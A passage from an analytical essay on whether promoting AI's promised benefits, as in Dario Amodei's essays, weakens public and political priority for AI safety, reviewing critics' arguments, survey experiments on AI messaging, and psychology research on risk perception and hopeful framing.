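Tegmark mentions that tobacco and oil companies have also made creative arguments against regulation, but he leaves open whether self-interest explains the case for scaling quickly. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has a firmer view. Its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, by Brennan, Kak and Myers West, treats talk of AGI as working in the industry's favor. One part of the report, *The AGI Mythology*, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments".

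AGI can play this part because the promise has no definite content or date, so nobody can check it, and because a technology that is supposed to solve everything outweighs any present harm. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centers do to the climate, arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how their product would solve the problem.

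According to the AI Now Institute, the same talk helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives, because AGI appears to be coming whatever they do. The institute compares the present with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI, but the program failed even by its own standards.

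In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna link promises of AI's benefits to investment. They mock the claim that AI is about to cure cancer and solve global warming, and report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion, nearly half of their investments, into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024. Money on that scale pays for faster development even if the promises don't change voters' minds.

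They also describe a more direct danger, which is that people who believe a promise may rely on a product that can't do what its makers claim. In 2023 a professor at Texas A&M University asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed its answer, and gave the whole class incomplete grades. Meta promoted its language model Galactica as able to summarize papers and solve mathematical problems. Scientists found that it made up citations, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. In such cases promising benefits makes AI less safe because users skip a check they would otherwise have made.

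Bender and Hanna doubt that AI can do most of what its sellers claim, but the argument about money and rules doesn't depend on their being right. A true promise of a cancer treatment would attract investors at least as well as a false one, and a lobbyist could use it just as effectively against a bill that might delay the treatment.

The argument also applies to companies that believe what they say, so Amodei's stated dislike of propaganda doesn't answer it. Bender and Hanna accept in *The AI Con* that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but argue that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". A better defense would be evidence that a company praises AI's benefits and also supports rules that bind it. Anthropic has done this to some extent by backing California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose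 safety information.

Zvi calls Anthropic's record mixed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of Amodei's 2026 essay, he recalls that the company used its preference for narrow, "surgical" rules to attack SB 1047, an earlier California bill that he also considered narrow. Even if Anthropic's record were perfect, other companies could still repeat Amodei's predictions while opposing regulation.

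These critics of the industry also disagree with Habryka and Tegmark. According to *The AI Con* (2025), net.wars' review of their book, Bender and Hanna see AI's boosters and those who predict doom as alike, since both neglect harms that are happening now. The AI Now Institute likewise writes that warnings about existential risk make AI look all-powerful and so help the companies that build it. A conditional vision, which presents AI's cures alongside the unsolved problem of controlling superhuman machines, would fix the fault Habryka found, but Bender and Hanna would still see it as hype and would think the warning makes the product sound even more impressive.

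### Competition for attention

The fourth claim is that every page or minute spent on benefits leaves less for risks. Bender and Hanna give an example in which discussion of hope and doom together displaced other topics. In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking participants for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities of disaster and of a good outcome. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 90%.

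Bender and Hanna think this kind of talk, especially about p(doom), leaves people "too distracted to see the daily harms being done in its name". They describe two Black residents of Detroit whom police arrested because facial recognition software had matched them to footage of someone else. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and spent eleven hours in custody. A forum that spends its time discussing the probabilities of salvation and extinction has less time for such cases.

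People who worry about extinction make the same complaint about talk of benefits. Shapira complained that Amodei had swept alignment "into almost a footnote". Another reader searched Amodei's and Anthropic's websites and reported that the word "extinction" appeared on neither, although Amodei had by then published a long and accessible essay on health, poverty and meaning. Amodei had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and raised the danger in written testimony to Congress, so the complaint was about which of his views he had explained at length to a wide audience.

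The obvious reply is that the total amount of attention can grow. Amodei's writing about cures prompted Tegmark's article, Habryka's comments and Zvi's review, all of which dealt with the control problem. An essay about curing cancer may also reach people who would never open one about AI risk, and some of them will read further. The strength of this reply depends on the setting. An online debate can grow as long as people keep writing, but a legislative hearing, a speech or a newspaper's front page has limited room, so adding a benefit means leaving something else out. Even online, the people who read the rebuttals are likely to be those who already cared about safety.

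### What critics missed in the 2026 essay

Amodei gave another answer in January 2026 by publishing *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses AI's risks at length. After that, nobody could say he had explained only the benefits to a wide public. But it came fifteen months after his essay on the benefits, and people who read the first essay have not necessarily read the second. Many people also read only summaries of such essays. One summary that Zvi links to, with three million views, mainly presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

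Zvi thought the 2026 essay was good in many respects, especially for people who know the basics and would listen to Amodei because of who he is, but he found three things missing. One was blunt language. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where Zvi would write that AI might take over or that everyone might die. Zvi thinks the milder term gives people who don't want to listen an excuse not to.

Zvi also wants stronger calls to action. Amodei starts with laws that make companies disclose what they are doing and would add stricter rules once there is clearer evidence of danger. Zvi agrees that disclosure is a good start, but he asks where Amodei would go next and worries that Anthropic's past reluctance will continue. Amodei also doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow down if necessary, which someone could support without wanting a slowdown now. Zvi suspects that it is too risky for Amodei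 to be seen discussing this, so he doesn't treat the silence as good evidence of what Amodei thinks.

Amodei also keeps an assumption from the 2024 essay, that AI will reach the level of a "country of geniuses" and more or less stay there while people deal with the consequences. Zvi expects such systems to improve themselves rapidly, so people would lose their chance to intervene long before the years Amodei discusses are over.

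Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, noticed that the burden of proof had shifted. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that developers should assume they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence that they weren't. In his 2026 essay, Amodei makes much stronger action depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Shapira interviewed Stewart about the essay in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, and they think Amodei is moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable, in the wrong direction.

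Amodei defends his restraint because he thinks that sensational warnings and demands for extreme measures without matching evidence produced a backlash against safety. Zvi blames the backlash mostly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and on the passage of time, since people relax when a predicted disaster hasn't happened yet. If Amodei is right, blunter language could have lowered the priority of safety. The essays can't settle whether it would have, because nobody knows how the same public would have reacted to a different text.

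Very little of this criticism concerns benefits. Critics made the same main complaints about Amodei when he wrote about risks as when he wrote about benefits, which suggests that the share of a text devoted to danger matters less than they had implied in 2024. A reader could finish the 2026 essay far more worried but no more willing to accept a delay, because Amodei also argues that slowing the technology substantially is untenable. If so, the essay needed to ask readers to give something up, and a writer could omit that request whether the subject was risks or benefits.

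### What each mechanism predicts

The four claims lead to different predictions, and a study can tell them apart if it measures more than general support for safety.

| Claim | Expected observation | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers take alignment for granted | They become more confident that developers will solve alignment, and less supportive even of safety work that delays nothing | Their confidence doesn't change, or they still name the unsolved problem after reading |
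| The prize becomes a reason to hurry | Support for delay falls, especially when the text mentions a rival, while support for safety research holds up | Readers tolerate at least as much delay as the control group |
| Sellers use promises to raise money and resist rules | Companies promise more when they seek investment or face a bill, and opponents of the bill cite those promises | Promises don't vary with commercial interests, or companies that make them support binding rules as often as others do |
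| Benefits displace risks | People mention fewer risks unprompted, and news reports and hearings give risks less space as benefits get more | Coverage of both grows, and people recall as many risks as before |

The first two claims both predict less support for delay, but a researcher can tell them apart by also asking readers how likely developers are to solve alignment. The researcher can also vary the text. If readers are forgetting a condition, repeating it at the end should reduce the effect. If they just want the benefits soon, repeating the condition should make little difference, but attributing the same benefits to controllable tools should make them more willing to wait for AGI.

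To detect displacement, an interviewer should ask people what comes to mind about AI before asking about particular dangers. Someone may rate extinction as likely as ever when asked about it, but no longer bring it up unprompted. A survey in which people only rate a list of risks would miss this.

The claim about sellers could be true even if no survey showed any effect, because investors and lobbyists can act on a promise without the public changing its mind. Testing it requires records of funding rounds, lobbying and public statements over several years. Timing alone would be weak evidence, since a company might publish an optimistic essay shortly before a vote only because it had just released a new model. It would be more informative to check whether legislators cited the promised benefits as the reason when they weakened or rejected a safety bill.

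## Experiments on messages about AI

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to read about AI's benefits or dangers and compared their answers. A text about benefits can make people much more hopeful about AI in the area it describes. It may also weaken support for regulation a little, but the best evidence for this falls just short of statistical significance. The main results don't show how such a text changes what people would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

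### A text about saving energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on 2,142 American adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 430. The control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Within each pair, one text cited scientists and the other cited a news article. The source made almost no difference, so the table combines the two versions.

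| Statement or question (scale from -100 to 100) | Control group average | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the environment positively | 8.5 | +20.5 | -29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | -4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Government should financially support AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | -6.3 |
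| AI will affect humanity positively | 32.8 | +1.8 (not significant) | -10.5 |
| Likely to buy a chatbot subscription | -47.3 | +8.0 | -4.1 (not significant) |

Beliefs about the environment changed the most, as expected, since both texts addressed them directly. Some of that change may reflect what people thought the researchers wanted to hear. Just before giving their own view, readers rated how positive or negative the text was on a similar slider, which the control group was not asked to do.

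The participants were also familiar with AI. In the control group, about 18% paid for a chatbot, and the average person used one at least once or twice a week. Heavy users in Anthropic's survey were less inclined than other people to slow AI down, so a sample with fewer heavy users might start with different views.

### Whether support for regulation fell

In their abstract, Brodeur and colleagues list "lower support for regulation" among the effects of positive messages, but they report in the body of the paper that this fall is not significant at the 5% level. A message with no effect would produce a difference at least as large 6.9% of the time.

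Even this figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a fall in support as evidence. The researchers could justify that choice because they had registered their prediction of a fall in advance. A two-sided test, which counts changes in either direction, would have given 13.8%. The result for the negative text also depends on this choice. The figure for its 5.4-point rise is 2.7% in a one-sided test and 5.3% in a two-sided one.

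A result that is not significant at the 5% level can still reflect a real effect. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost ten points to a rise of just over one. If the true fall were four points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed nearly three times as many people.

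Other ways of analyzing the data give similar results. Brodeur and colleagues had departed from their registered plan by relaxing an attention check, which kept 111 people they would otherwise have excluded, and by adjusting for two more characteristics, including how often people used AI. When they followed the plan exactly, support for regulation fell by 5.0 points, with a one-sided p-value of almost exactly 5%. The positive text probably lowered support slightly, but one experiment of this size can't establish that.

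The difference between the two texts is much clearer. Readers of the positive text supported regulation 9.7 points less than readers of the negative text, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. But more than half of that gap arose because the negative text raised support. Without a control group, researchers would have found the same gap and could easily have attributed all of it to the positive text.

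The effect may also be smaller for AI safety. The regulation in the survey would limit AI's damage to the environment, and people who saw the positive text read that AI helps the environment. Anyone who believed this had a direct reason to think the rule less necessary. A message about cancer treatments gives no such reason to drop a rule on testing whether developers can control their systems. A closer equivalent would be a message that AI is already solving its own safety problems. A message about cures could still reduce support for testing if people took the cures as a sign that developers had AI under control, or if they knew the tests would delay treatment. The survey's question about regulation did not mention delays or other drawbacks.

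### How far good news spreads

The positive text raised support for subsidies by 15.4 points, more than three times as much as it lowered support for regulation. The comparison is slightly unfair because the text was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidies were for heating and cooling equipment that uses AI. But a researcher who asked only about restrictions would have missed the largest change in policy views. If critics are right that a promised benefit becomes a reason to hurry, the effect might appear first as more support for spending on AI, with little change in support for safety rules.

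Only the negative text changed people's views of AI's effect on humanity. The fall was 10.5 points in the main analysis and between 7 and 9 in the alternatives, one of which was narrowly non-significant at the 5% level. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may be because the positive text was about buildings, whereas the negative one mentioned ChatGPT and discussed AI as a whole. So the result doesn't establish that only bad news affects people's general view of AI. A message promising that AI will cure most diseases is much broader than one about energy bills, and it might well change people's views of AI's effect on humanity.

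The question puts harm and benefit on a single scale, so it also can't show whether readers of the negative text feared AI more or expected less benefit from it.

One result suggests that people may not distinguish much between kinds of AI. After reading about AI that saves energy in buildings, participants were more willing to buy a subscription to a chatbot, a largely unrelated product. If so, this would be a problem for Max Tegmark's approach of encouraging people to welcome controllable tools but stay wary of AGI, because praise for the tools may also make people more comfortable with AGI. The evidence is thin, since the subscription question was one of many secondary questions and the same text didn't make people expect to use chatbots more.

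People who had read either text rated their knowledge of AI and the environment four to five points lower than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers suspect that many had never before had to reconcile AI's energy use with its ability to save energy. Critics also worry that good news makes people think a problem is handled, and on this one small measure the opposite happened.

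### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people on Prolific, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

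People who saw the existential-risk headlines rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the second study, they lowered ratings of those harms' impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with new participants in the third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within what chance could produce.

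That reversal shows the danger of relying on a single experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions. Even if all of them had been false, the 5% standard would have produced three or four apparent effects by chance, so they also reported figures corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, the 0.42-point fall just missed significance. If they had stopped after the second study, critics could have cited the fall as a sign of distraction. The regulation result from the energy experiment rests on one sample and has not been retested.

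These findings support the reply that attention to AI's dangers can grow, since people became more concerned about extinction without consistently worrying less about bias. Hearing about one danger may reinforce concern about another because both are reasons to be careful with the technology. Benefits might work differently because they are reasons to welcome it. The ratings also don't measure whether people would still mention a risk unprompted.

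The group that saw headlines about benefits could provide more direct evidence. Before the third study, Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and how much they favored AI governance. A fall in any of these after the benefit headlines would support the critics, and a rise would support Amodei. The article's main text reports the effects of the existential-risk headlines but not those of the benefit headlines. Other researchers can make the comparison using the data and code in a public archive. The petition results would be especially informative because signing is an action, though it takes little effort.

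### Hopeful articles against alarming ones

Other experiments compare a hopeful text with an alarming one. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021) reports a nationally representative online survey, conducted before ChatGPT existed, with questions about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the texts. Adding a picture to a message that was tested as text alone may therefore change the result.

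Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, made a similar comparison in Germany in August 2025. In their first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had given better answers to patients' questions than doctors had. One version emphasized progress and the other risks. People who read the progress version trusted the AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale.

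This figure applies only to articles that described the chatbot in neutral terms. Other versions called it warm and empathetic, or precise and objective. In the paper's estimates, the progress article's advantage was 0.03 points with the warm description and slightly negative with the precise one. The average across all three descriptions is about 0.14 points. Readers of the risk article trusted the chatbot more when the text also called it precise, so a reassuring description largely made up for the bad news. Someone judging a company's benefit message should therefore look at how it describes the system as well as what it promises.

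The trust questions measured whether people would rely on the chatbot and feel safe doing so, not how much priority they gave to safety. They are still relevant to another of the critics' concerns, because a hopeful article that raises trust could lead more people to skip checks, as in Bender and Hanna's examples. The experiment didn't test whether anyone checked the chatbot's answers.

In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or alarming article about AI and labor shortages and then talked to a real chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. The article had no direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, but Silva Luna and colleagues found a small indirect effect. People who had read the hopeful article were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, which accounted for a difference of about 0.05 points. Neither experiment included a neutral article, so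 it is unclear whether the hopeful article calmed people or the alarming one frightened them.

Hope did not explain the effect of the articles in either experiment. This is weak evidence against Amodei's view that people need hope as well as fear, because he was writing about the motivation to work for a good future and the researchers measured judgments of a chatbot. They warn that their samples may have been too small to detect weak indirect effects. But the result shows that a writer can't assume a hopeful text affects readers by giving them hope. It may only make them less afraid, which critics of benefit messages would consider a harm.

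### Texts close to a conditional vision

Some of the most relevant messages come from the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for people who campaign on AI's social effects. The institute, an American nonprofit that researches how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants were shown a short message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, except for a control group, which saw no message.

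The second experiment, with 2,931 people, included descriptions of a future in which AI improves life for everyone. In one version, companies disclose where their data come from and must obey rules that protect poor and minority communities. Another focuses on how people reach that future by making policy that puts the public interest ahead of corporate profit. Some participants read only one of these visions. Others first read a criticism of the present for having few rules and not holding developers accountable for harm. Another group read only the criticism.

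A vision preceded by the criticism is close to a conditional vision. It describes a good outcome and the changes that must come first, and makes clear that they haven't happened. But those changes concern bias and corporate accountability, not the problem of controlling powerful systems. The benefits are also vague. Improving the "quality of life for all" gives readers no particular treatment to wait for, so these texts would create less impatience than a promise to cure cancer.

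Comparing the groups could still show whether describing a good future strengthens a warning, as Amodei expects. It would if people who read both the criticism and the vision supported stricter rules more than those who read only the criticism. If adding the criticism to the vision increased support, people would seem to need an explicit reminder that the conditions are unmet. The combined texts are about twice as long as the others, so any difference could also be due to length alone.

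The surveys included questions suitable for measuring priority. The introduction to the policy questions warned that some measures might increase taxes. In the first experiment, the FrameWorks Institute also asked how much people would support halting AI development and use until an independent ethical assessment was complete and all concerns had been addressed. The second experiment appears to have kept this question. Because a halt is a real sacrifice, the question fits the definition of priority better than most poll questions do, although it didn't mention what people would lose.

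Neither the guide nor its methods supplement gives results for the visions. The published graphs cover other texts and show effects on people's understanding of AI, but not on their support for policies. For example, one text compared AI's output to an echo of powerful people's interests. It raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, by 6.5% over the control group. Texts explaining how people select data and design systems reduced belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6%.

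The visions are also missing from the guide's list of recommended texts, which may mean that they did no better than the others. This is weak evidence because, with twelve texts and a control group, each group had about 225 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The guide does encourage campaigners to describe a future in which AI serves the public, but as part of an appeal to justice.

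The third experiment could have shown the effect of milder good news about AI. One of its texts listed everyday uses of AI, such as filtering spam and warning people about bank fraud, and ended by saying that we need to be sure AI isn't used to cause harm. The survey asked whether reducing AI's potential harms should be an urgent priority for the government. The FrameWorks Institute's published graphs don't include a result for this text either.

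One of the FrameWorks Institute's findings is relevant to complacency, although the message it concerns doesn't promise benefits. The guide advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and to add that it isn't conscious in the way humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI might one day take over human societies. The institute welcomes the change because it wants people to think about bias and regulation instead of "unrealized dystopian concerns".

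Someone who worries about losing control of AI would see the same change as complacency. A system doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal its developers never intended, so the definition gives people no good reason to be less afraid. Zvi feared that Amodei's descriptions of benefits would lead people to assume that control is solved. The participants moved towards a similar assumption after reading a dry definition that mentioned no benefits. The evidence is limited, since the focus groups had only 36 participants and the later interviews 50, and neither included a comparison group that hadn't read the definition. But it suggests that simply explaining AI can make people less concerned about it, even if the writer doesn't intend that.

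### The results side by side

The experiments use different scales, so the table also gives each change as a percentage of its scale's range. For example, a five-point scale has a range of four points, so a change of 0.28 is 7% of the range. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because people don't use every scale in the same way.

| Experiment | Texts compared | Change | Share of scale |
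|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2,142 Americans | Energy benefits against no text | Belief in environmental benefit: +20.5 | 10% |
| Same experiment | Energy benefits against no text | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies: -4.2 (not significant) | 2% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, first study, 3,000 Americans | Existential-risk headlines against none | AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm: +0.28 | 7% |
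| Silva Luna and colleagues, 862 Germans | Progress article against risk article, neutral description | Trust in AI: +0.43 | 7% |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, 868 Germans | Progress article against risk article, then a chat | Trust in AI: +0.11 (not significant) | 2% |
| Bingaman and colleagues, nationally representative sample | "Social progress" against "Pandora's box" | More support for AI after "social progress" | Not comparable |
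| FrameWorks Institute, 3,379 Americans in its third experiment | Echo of powerful interests against no text | Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm: +6.5% | Not comparable |

The largest change is in a belief that the text directly addressed. The table's only figure for how a benefit text affects support for regulation is about a fifth as large. This is plausible, because people's views on regulation also depend on their politics and their opinion of companies, which a paragraph about energy doesn't change.

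The missing results for the visions matter because none of the results in the table compares a benefit-only message with a conditional vision. A writer who has decided to mention benefits therefore can't use the table to choose between the two.

### Lasting effects, sacrifices and catastrophic risk

The surveys recorded people's answers in the same session in which they read the text. The energy experiment took about five minutes, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that future research study how long the effects last and what role repeated exposure plays. The effect of one paragraph may soon fade, but a person who hears similar promises every week for years might change their views much more than the experiment measured.

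By 2024 and 2025, most people in the control groups would already have come across promises of AI's benefits and warnings about its dangers, and the control group in the energy experiment already expected AI to be good for humanity on balance. The experiments therefore measure the effect of reading one more text. If years of benefit messages had already made people less willing to slow AI down, this would be true of both the control group and the readers, so comparing them would not reveal it.

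Most of the policy questions let people support safety without giving up anything they wanted. A participant in the energy experiment could favor both subsidies for AI-enabled heating and stricter regulation of AI companies. If the question had explained that the regulation would delay the energy savings, support for it might have fallen much further among people who had just read about those savings, or it might have held up if they cared more about preventing the damage. The four-point estimate doesn't show which would have happened, because participants didn't have to choose between the regulation and faster savings.

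The experiments are also limited by the harms they covered. The energy experiment was about electricity use and emissions, and the FrameWorks Institute mainly studied bias. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about existential risk, but the results in their main text cover what people believe about it, not what they would give up to prevent it. All these experiments tested members of the public, so the results may not hold for legislators.

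## Evidence from psychology and climate communication

Few experiments on AI have tested the mechanisms that Amodei and his critics disagree about. Psychologists have studied some of these mechanisms for decades in research on nuclear power, students' ambitions and climate change. Their results give the critics good reason to think that praising a technology makes it seem safer. There is weaker evidence that picturing a good future makes people act, and it comes mostly from cases where people can see something they could do themselves.

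### Why a useful technology seems safer

People who consider a technology useful tend to consider it safe as well. In reality, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but dangerous ones without benefits rarely catch on. *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) tested whether changing one judgment changes the other. Participants read information designed to make a technology such as nuclear power look better or worse. Those who read that its benefits were high judged its risks to be lower.

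Finucane and colleagues explain this by an "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it. A text about cheap electricity makes a reader like nuclear power, which then seems less dangerous, although the text contained nothing about accidents.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on separate ten-point scales. They then read texts that stressed high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks, and rated everything again. The table shows how risk ratings changed after texts about benefits, and how benefit ratings changed after texts about risks.

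| What the texts stressed | What people rated | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | -0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | -0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | -1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

Risk and benefit were rated on separate scales, so the 0.62-point fall in perceived risk can't be a rise in hopefulness measured as lower risk. The fall is about 7% of the scale's range, similar to the effect of extinction headlines on beliefs about AI. Some of it may not be due to the praise. Perceived risk also fell by 0.14 points in the group that read about low benefits, although the theory predicts a rise. Every group read a text, so this smaller fall may come from answering the same question twice. If so, the praise itself lowered perceived risk by about half a point.

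Reports of this research often quote much stronger correlations, -0.74 in the original study and -0.87 and -0.84 in the two new samples. (A correlation of -1 would mean that one rating always falls in exact proportion as the other rises.) These correlations compare twelve combinations of text and technology, not individual people. They show that the effect nearly always runs in the same direction, but give little indication of its size.

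Efendic and colleagues also acknowledge that their replication leaves the explanation open, because they did not test whether feelings produced the effect. Readers may instead reason that nobody would rely so heavily on a very dangerous technology. The difference matters to writers on AI because stating that the control problem is unsolved would correct that mistaken inference but might do little to change a warm feeling.

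In the British sample, another 192 people read about both risks and benefits. Efendic and colleagues left them out of the analysis because a mixed text can't show how people's judgment of risks affects their judgment of benefits, or the reverse. That group would have been the most interesting for a writer choosing between a benefit-only message and a conditional vision.

### Enjoying success in advance

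Amodei expects a vivid picture of success to motivate people. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long argued that it can demotivate them. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011), she and Heather Barry Kappes propose that when people daydream about a wish coming true smoothly and without effort, they relax as if it already had.

In Kappes and Oettingen's first experiment, 164 female students imagined themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how good they looked and how everyone admired them, and half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. The researchers used systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, as a measure of energy. It fell by 1.7 points among the women who kept fantasizing and rose by 0.2 among those who questioned the shoes.

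In the next experiment, fifty students were told they would write an essay for a $200 prize, and imagined either that everything about winning went well or that it did not. Those who imagined it going well felt less energetic, at 2.18 against 2.75 on a five-point scale. The difference could have arisen because negative thoughts raised energy, so a third experiment compared students who imagined an ideal coming week with students who thought about the week in whatever way came to mind. Energy was again lower among those who imagined an ideal week, at 2.27 against 3.00, and a week later they also reported coping less well with everyday demands.

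The samples are small, and several of the differences are barely statistically significant. In the third experiment, 6 of the 23 students in the positive group did not return after a week, compared with 3 of 26 in the other group, so the comparison of their weeks covers only 40 people. Oettingen's later review with Peter Gollwitzer, *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (2019), still links such fantasies to "low energy, low effort, and little success", but both are proponents of the theory.

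In a fourth experiment, which is more directly relevant to promises of cures, energy fell further when the fantasy satisfied a pressing need than a weaker one. If the same holds for messages about AI, a description of a cancer treatment would most relax the people who most want one. But the students were daydreaming about their own lives, and feeling less energetic about an essay doesn't necessarily make someone less willing to support a law.

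Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the future they want and then think about what stands in the way. A student might picture passing an exam and then consider that she spends her evenings on her phone. Research on the method suggests that people have to imagine the future first, so that they see the present as an obstacle to it.

Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that mental contrasting leads people to commit to a goal if they think they are likely to succeed and to let go of it if they don't. A conditional vision of AI resembles a mental contrast, since it pairs the cures with the unsolved problem of control. On this theory, it should strengthen the resolve of readers who think researchers can solve that problem and weaken the resolve of readers who think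 they can't. The second post in the opening example, which ends "and nobody yet knows how", might therefore discourage some of its readers.

### Imagining a better society

Wishes for a whole society seem to work differently from wishes for oneself. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked people to write about their ideal society, then measured how willing they were to work for change, whether by talking to friends about it, giving money or volunteering.

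In an experiment with 201 Americans, those who wrote about a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale of such intentions, compared with 4.34 for a control group that wrote nothing. They were also less satisfied with their present society and less inclined to call it fair. They showed no greater wish to escape into daydreams, although Oettingen's work on personal fantasies suggests they would.

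Another experiment, with 197 people, tested mental contrasting directly. Some participants described only their ideal society, some described it and then the society they live in, and some described the two in reverse order. Two control groups wrote about their present society or an ordinary day. Participants who described their ideal society first, whether or not they then described the present one, intended to do more than the control groups, but those who described the present society before the ideal one did not.

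This only partly supports the view that people need to see an obstacle, because describing the utopia alone worked as well as contrasting it with the present. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who imagine an ideal society compare it with their own without being told to. That may be true, but the experiment didn't measure it. With about forty people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate advantage for contrasting.

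The participants also chose their own utopias, so they presumably liked them. Readers of an essay about AI get somebody else's, and Karnofsky found that people rate those poorly. *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, came closer to this situation by giving people ready-made visions. One was an ecological city with clean energy and just enough for everyone. The other was a city where advanced technology and an immense energy supply produce material abundance. In the first study, 124 Americans read about one of these cities or served as a control group.

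The description of the green city tended to make people who liked it more motivated to change society and more likely to act. Motivation was low among readers of the technological city description, even those who liked it. The researchers attribute part of the difference to participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people's contributions can make a difference. This belief was stronger among readers of the green vision and predicted their motivation.

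*Greens or space invaders* suggests that technological abundance might leave people passive because most expect technology to advance anyway and few can take part in developing it. Both reasons apply to AI. A typical benefit-only message describes a future much like the study's technological city, and Amodei thinks the market will deliver much of what he describes. But the study is small, and its two cities differ in more than technology. The green city also promises moderation, fairness and a healthy natural environment, any of which might have motivated people.

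Other research suggests that material gains may be the wrong part of the future to emphasize. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which 595 people imagined a society in 2050 that had limited climate change, legalized marijuana or changed in some other way. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education, technology, people's character and their values. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with present support for the change. Expecting better technology was not reliably associated with support.

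These are correlations, and they may arise because people who already favor a policy imagine that it will make everyone kinder. But if the link is causal, a list of cures and productivity gains omits what matters most, the prospect of people becoming kinder. A technological vision may even suggest a colder society. According to the review *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, people tend to expect future society to be more competent and less warm than today's.

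### What hope does for climate action

Climate campaigners have also debated whether hopeful messages help, and they have far more data than AI safety advocates. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) reports a main experiment in which 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about a real slowdown in the growth of global carbon emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made climate change seem less of a personal risk and caused less distress, which led to less motivation to cut emissions. It did not give people a stronger sense that action works, the benefit supporters of hopeful messages had predicted.

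According to the paper's subtitle, a focus on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", but a difference in motivation between good and bad news can also arise because the bad news increases it. The good news was also that the danger itself was shrinking, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be an announcement that researchers are getting better at controlling their systems, not a promise of cures.

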